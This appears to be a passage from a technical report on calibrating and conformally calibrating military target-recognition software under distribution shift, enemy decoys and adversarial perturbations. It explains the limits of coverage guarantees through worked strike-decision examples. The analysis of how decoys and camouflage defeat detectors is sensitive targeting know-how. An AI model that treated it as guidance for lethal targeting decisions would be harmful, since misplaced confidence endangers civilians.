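The argument does not assume that the network is accurate. A poor network gives true labels high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger, but coverage stays at 90 percent.

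The guarantee does, however, require exchangeability. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but 99 video frames of one parked tank and one frame of another vehicle are not, even if the same drone filmed them on the same road. In a new theatre, vehicles under nets will tend to have scores near the top of the ranking, so their chance of being in the lowest 90 places is no longer 90 percent.

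### What the 90 percent averages over

The guarantee holds on average over possible draws of the calibration cases, but an armed force draws them once and uses the resulting threshold. With a 90 percent target and 99 exchangeable calibration cases, that threshold's actual coverage falls between about 83 and 95 percent in 19 out of 20 draws. With 999 cases, the range narrows to between about 88 and 92 percent.

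The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all vehicles. Suppose a drone photographs 950 civilian and 50 military vehicles, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 900 of the civilian vehicles and none of the military ones. Coverage is still 90 percent. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a network has memorised 90 percent of a population and fails on the rest.

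When a conformal predictor with 90 percent coverage returns the set {tank}, the chance that the vehicle is a tank can be below 90 percent. Suppose that of 1,000 vehicles, 400 get a set containing every possible label, which always includes the right one, and 600 get a single label. Overall coverage of 90 percent requires 900 correct sets, so only 500 of the 600 single labels, or 83 percent, need to be right. The guarantee doesn't determine the error rate of the single labels, which are the most likely to prompt a strike.

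A commander would prefer 90 percent coverage for each individual target. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) cites proofs that useful prediction sets generally can't achieve this. Coverage within groups is possible, much as multicalibration is for probabilities. The oldest method splits the cases into separate groups and sets a threshold for each. The paper extends this to overlapping groups that may depend on the label as well as the image, such as "military vehicles" and "vehicles in snow". The error in each group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in the group, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases.

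Such groups also protect against a simple kind of shift. If the sets cover 90 percent of vehicles in each of snow, sand and forest, they will cover 90 percent of any mixture of the three, as long as vehicles within each terrain look as they did before.

### How far coverage can fall

*Total variation distance* measures the size of a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage can't fall by more than this distance, because "the set contains the true label" is itself an event. If the distance is 0.4, a 90 percent guarantee becomes

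0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

Coverage can fall from 90 percent to 50 percent when 40 percent of the vehicles change. Suppose the prediction sets cover 90 of 100 vehicles in the old theatre. In the new theatre, vehicles under nets, which the network never recognises, replace 40 of those 90, and the other 60 vehicles stay the same. The sets now cover 50. If the 40 new vehicles had been easy to recognise, coverage would have stayed at 90 percent, so the calculation gives the minimum coverage, not the expected coverage.

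The floor is hard to use because the user has to know the distance. The distance between desert photographs and jungle photographs is close to 1, since almost any pixel statistic tells them apart, so the floor is zero. The relevant distance is how far the scores have moved, which may be much smaller if the network ignores the background. But these scores are computed for the true labels, so measuring their movement directly requires verified labels from the new theatre.

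Tibshirani and colleagues measured a milder loss of coverage on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. They built ranges meant to contain the true noise level 90 percent of the time, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. Average coverage was 90.2 percent on ordinary test data, but fell to 82.2 percent when they resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions.

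### Reweighting for covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues propose a repair that assumes covariate shift and weights each old score by Q(x)/P(x), the same ratio used in weighted recalibration. The new image also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely high score as a precaution. The threshold is the lowest score for which the old cases at or below it have at least 90 percent of the total weight, including the new image's.

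Suppose trees appear in 10 percent of the old theatre's images and 55 percent of the new one's. An old image with trees gets a weight of 5.5, and one without gets 0.5. If 10 of the 99 calibration images show trees, those 10 carry more than half of the total weight. A common formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 30, so the 99 images provide roughly as much information as 30 unweighted ones.

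A new image with a weight above about 11 would make up more than a tenth of the total weight. The threshold would then be infinite, and the prediction set would contain every label. This is sensible for a kind of image that hardly occurs in the old data.

On the wing data, weighting restored average coverage to 90.8 percent, though coverage varied more between splits because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. An air force would have to estimate them from unlabelled images, which requires the same conditions as weighted recalibration. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the new distribution must be fixed beforehand. An enemy breaks that condition by learning which vehicles the software recognises and then disguising them.

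A version of conformal prediction for label shift weights each case by the ratio of its class's new base rate to its old one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). Like the base-rate correction, it fails under camouflage.

### Weights chosen in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the kind of shift. The user gives each old case a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually with higher weights for recent cases. The guarantee becomes

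coverage ≥ 1 − a − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of old case i, and the distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds.

Suppose a force has 100 peacetime cases from home, each with a distance of 0.5, and 50 cases from the theatre last month, each with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage is 56 percent. Reducing the weight of the peacetime cases to 0.1 raises it to 80 percent, and dropping them raises it to 88 percent.

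Nobody knows these distances in practice, so the formula justifies giving more weight to recent cases but can't be used to guarantee a coverage figure for a real theatre. Fixed weights are still safer in one respect than weights based on image ratios. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that fixed weights don't weaken the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable. Badly estimated image ratios can reduce coverage even when nothing has shifted.

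Barber and colleagues tested their weighted method on Australian electricity data. Coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90 percent target for a long stretch, while coverage under the weighted version stayed close to it. Electricity use becomes known soon after each prediction, so recent labelled cases are always available. A military force that can't check last month's estimates against what was actually there has no recent labelled cases to weight more heavily.

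### Sets that allow for a bounded shift

Another approach enlarges the prediction sets enough to keep the coverage guarantee under any shift up to a stated size. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes that size with two numbers. The first limits how far an individual case may move, for instance through sensor noise, and the second limits the share of cases that may change completely. Both limits carry over from the images to the scores, which are much simpler.

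Suppose the developers have 99 calibration cases and want 90 percent coverage even if every score rises by up to 0.05 and 5 percent of cases change completely. They take the 95th smallest score, which would give 95 percent coverage if the data did not change, and add 0.05 to it. The added 0.05 offsets the small increases, and the complete changes can lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points, to 90 percent.

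If the share that may change completely reaches 10 percent, no finite threshold can guarantee 90 percent coverage, so the set must contain every label. A total variation distance of 0.4 is far above that limit, and at that distance the method's guaranteed sets would give an operator no information.

These sets can allow for vehicles that never appeared in the old data, which weighting by image ratios can't. But they require someone to state the maximum size of the shift. In a factory, the physics of the sensor may set that limit, but in war it depends on how much the enemy can change the appearance of its vehicles, and an intelligence estimate of that could be badly wrong.

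### Learning from unlabelled images

Drones supply plenty of unlabelled images, and some recent methods use them to correct the threshold. Correia and Louizos use the fact that the software can compute a score for every possible label without knowing which is true. If an image's labels score 0.16, 0.89 and 0.96, the true label's score is one of these three. Each image's lowest and highest scores, collected over many images, set limits on how far coverage may have moved, and the method weights the old cases to tighten those limits. The limits apply to the average loss of coverage over all possible targets, so they don't guarantee coverage at the 90 percent target in particular, and they can be loose.

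Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the network's own answers as substitute labels in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, which the US Army Research Office partly funded. If those answers are used unchanged, the threshold comes out too low, because the network's chosen label always has the lowest score. The prediction sets then hold at most one label, and their coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy.

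Their improved method keeps the network's answer when the network is confident and substitutes a random label when it is uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. The developers use old labelled data to decide how uncertain the network must be before the method makes this substitution.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have ten classes, with a coverage target of 80 percent. Each cell gives coverage and then the average number of labels per set. The last column shows what calibration with true labels from the new data would achieve.

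| Noise added | Old labelled data | Network's own answers | Improved method | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% / 0.9 | 70% / 0.8 | 90% / 1.5 | 80% / 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 52% / 0.9 | 49% / 0.8 | 91% / 3.8 | 80% / 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 30% / 0.8 | 29% / 0.8 | 78% / 4.8 | 80% / 5.1 |

With old calibration data, coverage collapsed but the sets stayed small, so an operator looking only at the screen would not have noticed the problem. The improved method did much better on these photographs, though its sets were larger than necessary under mild and medium noise. On handwritten digits with the heaviest noise, its coverage was only 53 percent, and an operator could not have detected the shortfall from unlabelled images alone.

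The method's guarantee assumes that each class's appearance changes by a limited amount and that the base rates stay the same. If the base rates change, the guaranteed coverage falls further, by the total variation distance between the old and new rates. Going from a test where half the vehicles are military to a road where 5 percent are would lower it by another 45 percentage points.

### Labels from the new theatre

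Zhou, Fathony and colleagues accept that an unknown shift requires some new labels, and try to make better use of a small number. They leave the old network unchanged and split the newly labelled cases into two parts. They use the first part to train an "audit" model, which estimates the chance that the old network's answer is right. Its inputs can include the network's confidence, the image's distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble. They use the second part to set the conformal threshold.

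For a choice between "military" and "civilian", the audit model's estimate replaces the old network's confidence. If the old network labels a vehicle military and the audit model estimates a 60 percent chance that the label is right, the new probabilities are 0.6 for military and 0.4 for civilian. The conformal step then builds prediction sets from these probabilities. A bad audit model makes the sets less useful but doesn't affect average coverage, because the calibration cases come from the new theatre.

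Recalibrating on new labelled cases removes the need to know what kind of shift has occurred, but those cases must still be exchangeable with the vehicles the software will process next. Vehicles that troops have captured or inspected are easier to verify than vehicles behind enemy lines, and a threshold set on the first group carries no guarantee for the second. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues use fraud detection as their main example of a changing setting. Banks often learn which payments were fraudulent, though slowly and at some cost.

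### Adjusting the error rate after each outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* uses outcomes as they arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working rate a(t), which changes after every verified case:

a(t + 1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t)).

Here a is the target error rate, g is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises the rate by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

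Suppose the working rate starts at 0.1 and the software misses three vehicles in a row. The rate falls to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. With 99 calibration cases, any rate below 0.01 produces a set containing every label, so the next nine sets can't miss. After those nine hits, the working rate is back at 0.01.

This behaviour leads to a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Below zero, the sets contain every label and the working rate must rise. Above one, the sets are empty and it must fall. It therefore always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up all the updates over T cases shows that the average error rate differs from the target by exactly |a(T + 1) − a(1)| / (gT). If a(1) is 0.1, this is at most

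(0.9 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T) = 19/T.

Over 100 verified outcomes, the average error rate is within 0.19 of the target, so coverage could be as low as 71 percent. Over 1,000, it is within 0.019, so coverage is at least 88 percent. A smaller step makes the sets steadier but weakens the bound. With g = 0.005, it takes about 9,500 outcomes to guarantee an error rate within 0.019 of the target.

The guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses every vehicle, but it applies only to average coverage over the whole run, so it is weak for any one day. A method that returned every label for 90 vehicles and an empty set for the next ten would exactly meet a 90 percent coverage target without helping to identify any of them.

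Gibbs and Candès also gave a result on coverage over shorter periods, but it assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data followed a particular random process and that nobody refitted the model. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), says that none of these assumptions is reasonable in practice and proves a related result without them.

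The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes a simpler alternative that recalibrates on a fixed window of recent outcomes. Both methods stop adjusting when there are no new verified outcomes, which are scarce in war.

### Set size as an alarm

An operator who can't see outcomes might at least watch the size of the prediction sets and treat sudden growth as a warning. Bhattacharjee and Jung tested this at the German Aerospace Center (*Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, 2024). They trained four networks to sort satellite images into ten types of land, then added three kinds of sensor noise to the images.

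With a target of 95 percent coverage, ResNet50's average set grew as hoped, from 1.2 labels on clean images to more than seven under heavy noise of the most common kind. Two other networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet161, remained highly confident and their sets barely grew, so an alarm based on set size would have failed on the networks that most needed one. InceptionV3's average set even shrank slightly, from 1.005 labels to 0.956.

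Bhattacharjee and Jung recommend choosing a network that becomes uncertain under noise. A force could test for this at home by adding noise to its own images. But the test would show little about whether the network also becomes uncertain when images contain netting or unfamiliar vehicles, because those images may be sharp.

### Radar targets of unknown types

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, calibrate the confidence of networks that recognize military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. They use the calibrated confidence to produce prediction sets that contain the true target, with an error rate the user chooses. They consider both closed-set problems, in which the network was trained on every vehicle type it encounters, and open-set problems, which include unknown types.

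They use only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. Measured images matter because synthetic ones are not exchangeable with real radar images. But the smaller the measured sample, the more the threshold depends on chance, as with the 99 cases above.

Even a prediction set containing every label will miss a new type of tank if "unknown" isn't one of the labels, so calibrating on known types can't solve this problem. Suppose the sets cover 90 percent of known vehicles. If 5 percent of all vehicles are of unknown types, overall coverage is 85.5 percent, and if half are, it is 45 percent. Adding an "unknown" label makes full coverage possible again, but calibrating it requires example vehicles to stand in for the unknown ones. Any guarantee then depends on the enemy's new vehicles being exchangeable with the stand-ins.

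### Rescue robots and a detector that falls silent

Developers of search-and-rescue robots, like developers of radar classifiers, often train on simulated scenes. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models already in use on a four-legged robot, using simulated images of a disaster-training arena and photographs of the real arena. ("SAR" in the title means search and rescue.) The study is civilian and small, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images from one arena.

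The first is a detector that marks the pixels of objects and surfaces and leaves the rest blank. Its ECE was 0.448 in simulation, which is very poor. On real photographs its ECE was 0.035, and it labeled 98.5 percent of the scored pixels correctly. The detector seemed to work far better on real photographs than in the simulation its developers had prepared it for.

The detector labelled 6 percent of all pixels in simulation but only 1 percent in the photographs. ECE leaves out whatever a detector doesn't mark, such as tanks missed under nets, so the result describes only a few easy patches where its confidence was close to 1.

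Software can withhold labels on purpose, but the operator has to know when it does, because an unlabelled area on a targeting map is easy to mistake for an empty one. Argüello Ron and colleagues point out that the display wouldn't show a robot's operator that the software had withheld a label, and they want developers to report the share of the scene labelled alongside accuracy and calibration.

Temperature scaling made the detector's calibration on the photographs much worse, raising the ECE from 0.035 to 0.642. The detector had been badly overconfident in simulation, so the fitted temperature was high, at about 19. Nearly all of its predictions on the photographs were correct, but this temperature lowered their confidence, which would have averaged about 0.34 on those pixels.

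The second model classifies small patches of terrain. Its ECE was 0.385 in simulation and 0.403 on photographs, a difference too small to establish with so few images. Temperature scaling fitted in simulation reduced the error on photographs to 0.067, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.071. Recalibrating in simulation therefore helped this model but badly harmed the first, which ran on the same robot, and telling the two cases apart required labelled photographs.

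Split conformal prediction and the version weighted for covariate shift both returned all five classes for every patch, so coverage was 100 percent but the sets gave no information about the terrain. The researchers attribute this to the model's extreme confidence rather than the move to real images, since the same thing happened in simulation. Their score adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards until it reaches the true one. If the model gives nearly all its probability to one class, the sum is close to 1 whether that class is right or wrong. Because 87 percent of the calibration scores were practically equal to 1, the threshold was 1 and every class was included.

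Reweighting old cases relies on overlap between the old and new data. Simple colour and brightness statistics were enough to distinguish simulated from real images almost perfectly, which suggests that the two overlap very little.

Softening the probabilities with a temperature before scoring helped somewhat. With a 90 percent target, coverage was 86 percent in simulation and 93 percent on photographs, and each prediction set contained about four of the five classes. Adaptive conformal inference did best, with 90.7 percent coverage and an average of 3.5 classes per set.

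The adaptive method's close match to the target coverage is unsurprising, because with a step size of 0.01 and more than 10,000 outcomes, the standard bound already limits the gap to about 0.9 percentage points. The set size is more informative. The sets averaged 3.5 of the five classes, so they ruled out little. The adaptive method also received the true label of each real patch after its prediction, while the other methods had only simulated labels. No one would be able to supply those labels to a robot in a collapsed building or a drone over enemy territory.

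## Calibration against an enemy who adapts

So far this report has mostly covered data shifts that nobody chose, such as those caused by fog or a new season. An opponent can cause a shift deliberately, after seeing what the software's user attacks. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but an army that notices which of its vehicles get hit will change how it parks, paints and moves them.

### Sixty decoys

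Suppose a detector gives 100 objects a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them are tanks. The enemy then puts out 60 decoys that also score 0.9. Now 90 of 160 detections are tanks, or 56 percent. The model hasn't changed, and every real tank looks and scores as it did before, but the detector is now overconfident by 34 percentage points.

The unlabelled images show only that the number of detections has risen from 100 to 160. If 60 real tanks had arrived instead, the count would be the same, but 94 percent of the detections would be tanks.

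Decoys cause the base-rate correction to raise the probability when it should lower it. In the earlier road example, 280 of 2,000 vehicles scored 0.9, and the correction rightly lowered that score to 0.32. With 60 decoys on the road, 340 of 2,060 objects score 0.9. The correction attributes the extra detections to more military vehicles, so its estimate of the base rate rises from 5 to 8 percent and the corrected probability rises from 0.32 to 0.44. Only 90 of those 340 objects are military vehicles, so the true share has fallen to 0.26.

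If the force checks enough detections to learn about the decoys, it can recalibrate the original detector so that a score of 0.9 becomes 0.56. The enemy can then remove the decoys, which leaves the recalibrated detector underconfident by the same 34 percentage points.

### When acting on a forecast changes what it forecasts

Researchers call a problem *strategic classification* when the people being classified can change their features, by spending money or effort, to get a better result. A loan applicant who learns that the lender's model gives higher scores to people with several credit cards may open more of them, which raises the score but not the chance of repayment. Paying off old debts may raise both. Only the first change harms calibration. A decoy is like the extra credit cards, because it changes the score of a patch of ground without changing whether a tank is there.

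Cost limits how much of this an enemy will do. If a decoy costs $10,000 and the enemy values each missile a decoy draws at $100,000, building one is worthwhile when its chance of drawing a missile is above 10 percent. That chance depends on which detections the other side attacks, so a force that attacks more readily gives the enemy more reason to build decoys.

*Performative prediction* is the broader term for predictions that affect their own outcomes through the actions they prompt. A forecast that insurgents will attack a road may lead a commander to close it, and then no attack comes. With a target detector, the enemy responds to strikes by using decoys, and recalibrating the detector to account for the decoys changes the probabilities that guide later strikes.

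Does this loop settle if the force keeps retraining? Suppose the force gives its top-scoring detections a probability p of being tanks each month, and sets next month's p to the share of this month's that really were tanks. The enemy puts out more decoys when p is high. When p is 0.7, the true share is also 0.7, and when p moves away from 0.7, the true share moves s times as far in the opposite direction.

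| Strength of the enemy's reaction (s) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

Each retraining multiplies the distance from 0.7 by s. If s is below 1 (a contraction, in mathematical terms), the probabilities converge on a value that is correct given the enemy's reaction to it. If s is 1, they cycle forever, and if s is above 1, the swings grow. All three cases settle if the force moves p only halfway towards the latest true share each time.

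A fixed threshold for strikes can keep the estimate p from ever settling. Suppose the force attacks when p is at least 0.7, and the enemy puts out its 60 decoys only while the attacks continue. The true share is then 0.56 when p is at least 0.7 and 0.9 when p is lower, so no value of p matches the share it leads to. With monthly recalibration, p alternates between 0.9 and 0.56 and is wrong by 34 points every time. Moving p only halfway toward the latest share each month narrows the swing to between about 0.67 and 0.79 but does not end it.

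Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this loop among cooperating robots, in research partly funded by the US Army. The robots keep a safety margin based on past errors. A new margin changes their paths, and so changes the errors that the margin is meant to cover. After each batch of missions, the method therefore updates the margin and adds an allowance for how far the errors could move in response. The allowance comes from bounds on how strongly the robots' own movements and software react to a change in the margin, but someone would have to guess the bound for an enemy's reaction.

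### Dawid's forecaster, who expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster could try to model the enemy's reactions from the start. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who states a probability each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all the forecasts follow from one probability distribution by the rules of probability. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must be just as certain of being calibrated on any endless selection of days chosen using only information available beforehand, such as all the days that follow a rainy one.

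The theorem concerns what the forecaster believes, and Dawid found it troubling. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature that they believe the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. A coherent forecaster must expect the results to behave like tosses of a fair coin. Even if the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 percent of days for years, the forecaster must still expect it to do so on only 50 percent of days from then on. Correcting later forecasts because of the poor record would be incoherent.

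In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone can be coherent while being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

By the same logic, a Bayesian network whose prior gives decoys almost no probability implies that its own forecasts will be calibrated, even on a road lined with decoys. Dawid also shows that, under fairly weak conditions, forecasts do become calibrated if the forecaster's set of possible models includes the true one. For a force at war, that set would have to include how the enemy actually reacts. Dawid advises treating any forecasting system as provisional, and modifying or discarding it when its record is clearly bad. That is sound advice for target software, though Dawid admits that the replacement may not do better.

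### Why no fixed rule is always calibrated

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could be. In the proof, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast, by a rule under which the two are never equal. Under one such rule, the chance of rain is x + 0.5 for any forecast x up to 0.5, and 1 − x for any higher forecast. It then rains 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.3, and 10 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.9.

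The argument applies to every *deterministic* rule, meaning one whose forecast is fully determined by the history. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes an even simpler opponent, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. At the strike threshold of 0.7, the true share of tanks jumps from one side of the forecast to the other without ever equalling it, which causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

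An enemy can do this on purpose only if it knows the forecast. An enemy that had captured a copy of the software could in principle work out the software's scores in advance, but one that only sees which vehicles get hit knows much less.

### Why randomising works

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the data. Nature can always find data on which the forecasts do badly if the forecaster does not randomise. By randomising, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the data.

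Hart's own proof is short:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices in it. The forecaster could then state the true probability each day, rounded to a fixed list of values, and would be nearly calibrated after enough days.
2. So for every strategy of the opponent, some forecasting strategy does well against it.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which each side has finitely many options and may randomise among them. If one side has a good reply to every strategy of the other, it also has a single strategy that does as well against all of them.

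The third step is the surprising one. Hart compares it to arguing from "every child has a mother" to "there is a mother of all children", which is normally a fallacy.

The proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Foster and Hart construct one in their 2021 paper, and it needs little more than a tally. For each forecast x, the forecaster counts the tanks among the detections given x and subtracts the number there would have been if x were correct. The difference is the gap at x. For example, if 0.6 has come up 50 times with 34 tanks, where 30 would have been correct, its gap is +4. If 0.7 has come up 60 times with 40 tanks, where 42 would have been correct, its gap is −2.

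For the next detection, the rule picks one of these two neighbouring values at random, with chances inversely proportional to the size of their gaps, so it picks 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. This is meant to keep the sum of all the squared gaps from growing quickly. A new detection changes that sum by roughly 2 × gap × (a − x), where x is the value picked and a is 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else.

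| Forecast drawn | Change if it is a tank | Change if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (probability 1/3) | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| 0.7 (probability 2/3) | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Average | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The average change is the same whichever object the enemy puts there, so the enemy can't gain by choosing. The change is small because the two forecasts are close together, and a finer list of values makes it smaller. But if the enemy sees which forecast was drawn before choosing, it can place a tank after every 0.6 and a decoy after every 0.7. The sum then grows by about 2.9 per detection, more than ten times as fast.

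The calibration procedure only makes today's error offset yesterday's, so Foster and Hart call it "backcasting". It doesn't predict anything about the next object. It also needs little randomness. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that choosing randomly between two adjacent values hides only the last digit of the forecast.

### Later results, up to 2026

Vovk and Shafer strengthened the Foster–Vohra result. They imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecasts, and they treat each betting strategy as a statistical test. Randomised forecasts can withstand every such strategy, so they can pass tests much more demanding than calibration over the whole sequence. This work led to *defensive forecasting*, which picks each probability so that a sceptic can't profit from betting against it.

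*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without randomising if it may state two nearby values, such as 0.6 and 0.7, and is judged by whichever is closer to the outcome. After T outcomes, the error beyond a chosen tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With randomised single forecasts, the error generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

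Foster and Hart relax the definition differently. Their *continuous calibration* pools nearby forecasts gradually, so 0.69 and 0.70 count as almost the same forecast. A deterministic rule can achieve this even if the opponent sees each forecast before acting, a property they call leakiness. This property would be valuable to a force whose software the enemy has obtained.

A sharp strike threshold would undo most of the benefit. If the enemy who puts out decoys only when the forecast is 0.7 or more can see every forecast, a continuously calibrated rule could keep its forecasts close to 0.7, with 59 percent just above the threshold and the rest just below. Across all these detections, 70 percent are tanks, which matches the forecasts. But the force attacks only the detections above the threshold, and 56 percent of those are tanks. Foster and Hart have in mind users whose actions change smoothly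 with the forecast, for instance by randomising when a decision is close. An armed force could hardly decide at random whether to attack something, but it could choose at random which borderline detections get a second look.

In the newest of these results, *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. They then show that this is equivalent to a guarantee of no *regret*. This means that someone who always takes the best action according to the forecasts could not have done better in the long run by consistently taking some other action whenever a given forecast came up. The guarantee holds for any goals, as long as gains and losses are bounded.

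In the decoy example, suppose hitting a tank gains 1 and wasting a missile loses 2, so a strike is worthwhile only if the probability of a tank is above two-thirds. A force that trusts the forecast of 0.9 attacks all 160 objects, gaining 90 and losing 140. Attacking none would have given zero, so the force's regret is 50. With a forecast of 0.56, which is below the threshold, it would not have attacked.

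However, regret compares the force's action with alternatives on the same 160 objects, without accounting for how the enemy would have responded to those alternatives. If the force had never attacked, the enemy might not have used decoys, and the 100 detections would have been worth attacking. A calibrated forecaster can therefore have zero regret and still leave its user in a harmful cycle of action and response with the enemy.

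### What the guarantee is worth in war

The theory requires the forecaster to learn every outcome before making the next forecast, as adaptive conformal inference also does, but in war many outcomes arrive late or never. The number of outcomes is also a problem. Hart shows that N³ outcomes are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/N, which works out to 1,000 verified detections for an error of 0.1, 8,000 for 0.05 and a million for 0.01. His measure is stricter than Gupta and Ramdas's because it has no tolerance, and he cites a 2021 proof that no method can guarantee that error by this measure will shrink as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of outcomes.

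Even then, the guarantee applies only to the record as a whole. Suppose a model gives 200 detections a 0.7 probability of being tanks, and 56 of the first 100 are tanks, as are 84 of the next 100. The total of 140 matches the forecast exactly, although the forecasts were 14 percentage points off in each half. Hedging tends to produce records like this because it cancels old errors with new ones. The later errors don't help crews who acted on the first 100 forecasts.

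A forecaster can also pass the test while giving almost no information, like the detector that gave every object the base rate. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 percent and is always right. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The second forecaster would also fail a calibration test limited to the days after rain, because it never rains on those days.

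Foster and Hart's remedy is *calibeating*, which starts from a forecaster that can already tell cases apart. The simplest version replaces each of the old detector's scores with the share of detections at that score that have proved to be tanks so far. The resulting Brier score is about as good as the old detector's would have been after perfect recalibration in hindsight. For the 200 objects in the first worked example, this lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to about 0.214, which is an improvement. The method preserves the old detector's ability to distinguish tanks from other objects, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

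But it can't separate objects that the old detector scores alike. After the 60 decoys appear, the running share for 0.9 drifts down towards 0.56, and the decoys and the tanks both get that number. Foster and Hart show in their 2026 paper that calibeating under the Brier score doesn't imply calibeating under other proper scores, so a repair that looks good by one measure may lose useful information by another. They give more elaborate versions that avoid this.

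All of this assumes the worst possible opponent, and real ones are weaker. Decoys cost money and take time to place. The enemy usually sees the strikes but not the detector's scores, and it may misread why one vehicle was hit and another wasn't. A force that checks its detections faster than the enemy adapts may therefore do much better than the theory guarantees. In the decoy example, suppose the force verifies 20 randomly chosen detections scored 0.9 and raises an alarm if 13 or fewer are tanks. A calibrated detector would set off the alarm about once in 400 times. With the decoys in place, the alarm would go off about 85 percent of the time. A few well-chosen checks can show that something has changed, though they can't restore calibration to within a point or two.

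### Prediction sets built to withstand tampering

Most research on deceiving image classifiers concerns *adversarial perturbations*, small changes that make a network misclassify an image and are often too slight for a person to notice. Conformal prediction can allow for these as it can for other small shifts. If no permitted change can raise the true label's score by more than M, adding M to the threshold preserves the coverage guarantee, whichever permitted change the opponent picks.

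The hard part is finding M. One approach averages the network's scores over many copies of the image with random noise added. A small change to the image can shift this average only by a limited amount, which the developers can calculate. Aolaritei and colleagues note that adversarial methods tend to produce overly cautious sets, and that later work has made them smaller by assuming more about the form of the tampering.

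Robustness makes the sets larger. With the earlier threshold of 0.70, a set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30, so an image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 gets one label. If M is 0.15, the threshold rises to 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, and the same image gets all three.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their prediction sets, which allow for small changes to every case and complete changes to a few, on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. To include the correct label 90 percent of the time, the sets needed about seven labels per image, out of 182 possible animals and other classes. A shortlist of that length may be useful to a biologist, but it is little use to a gunner if the possible vehicle types include an ambulance.

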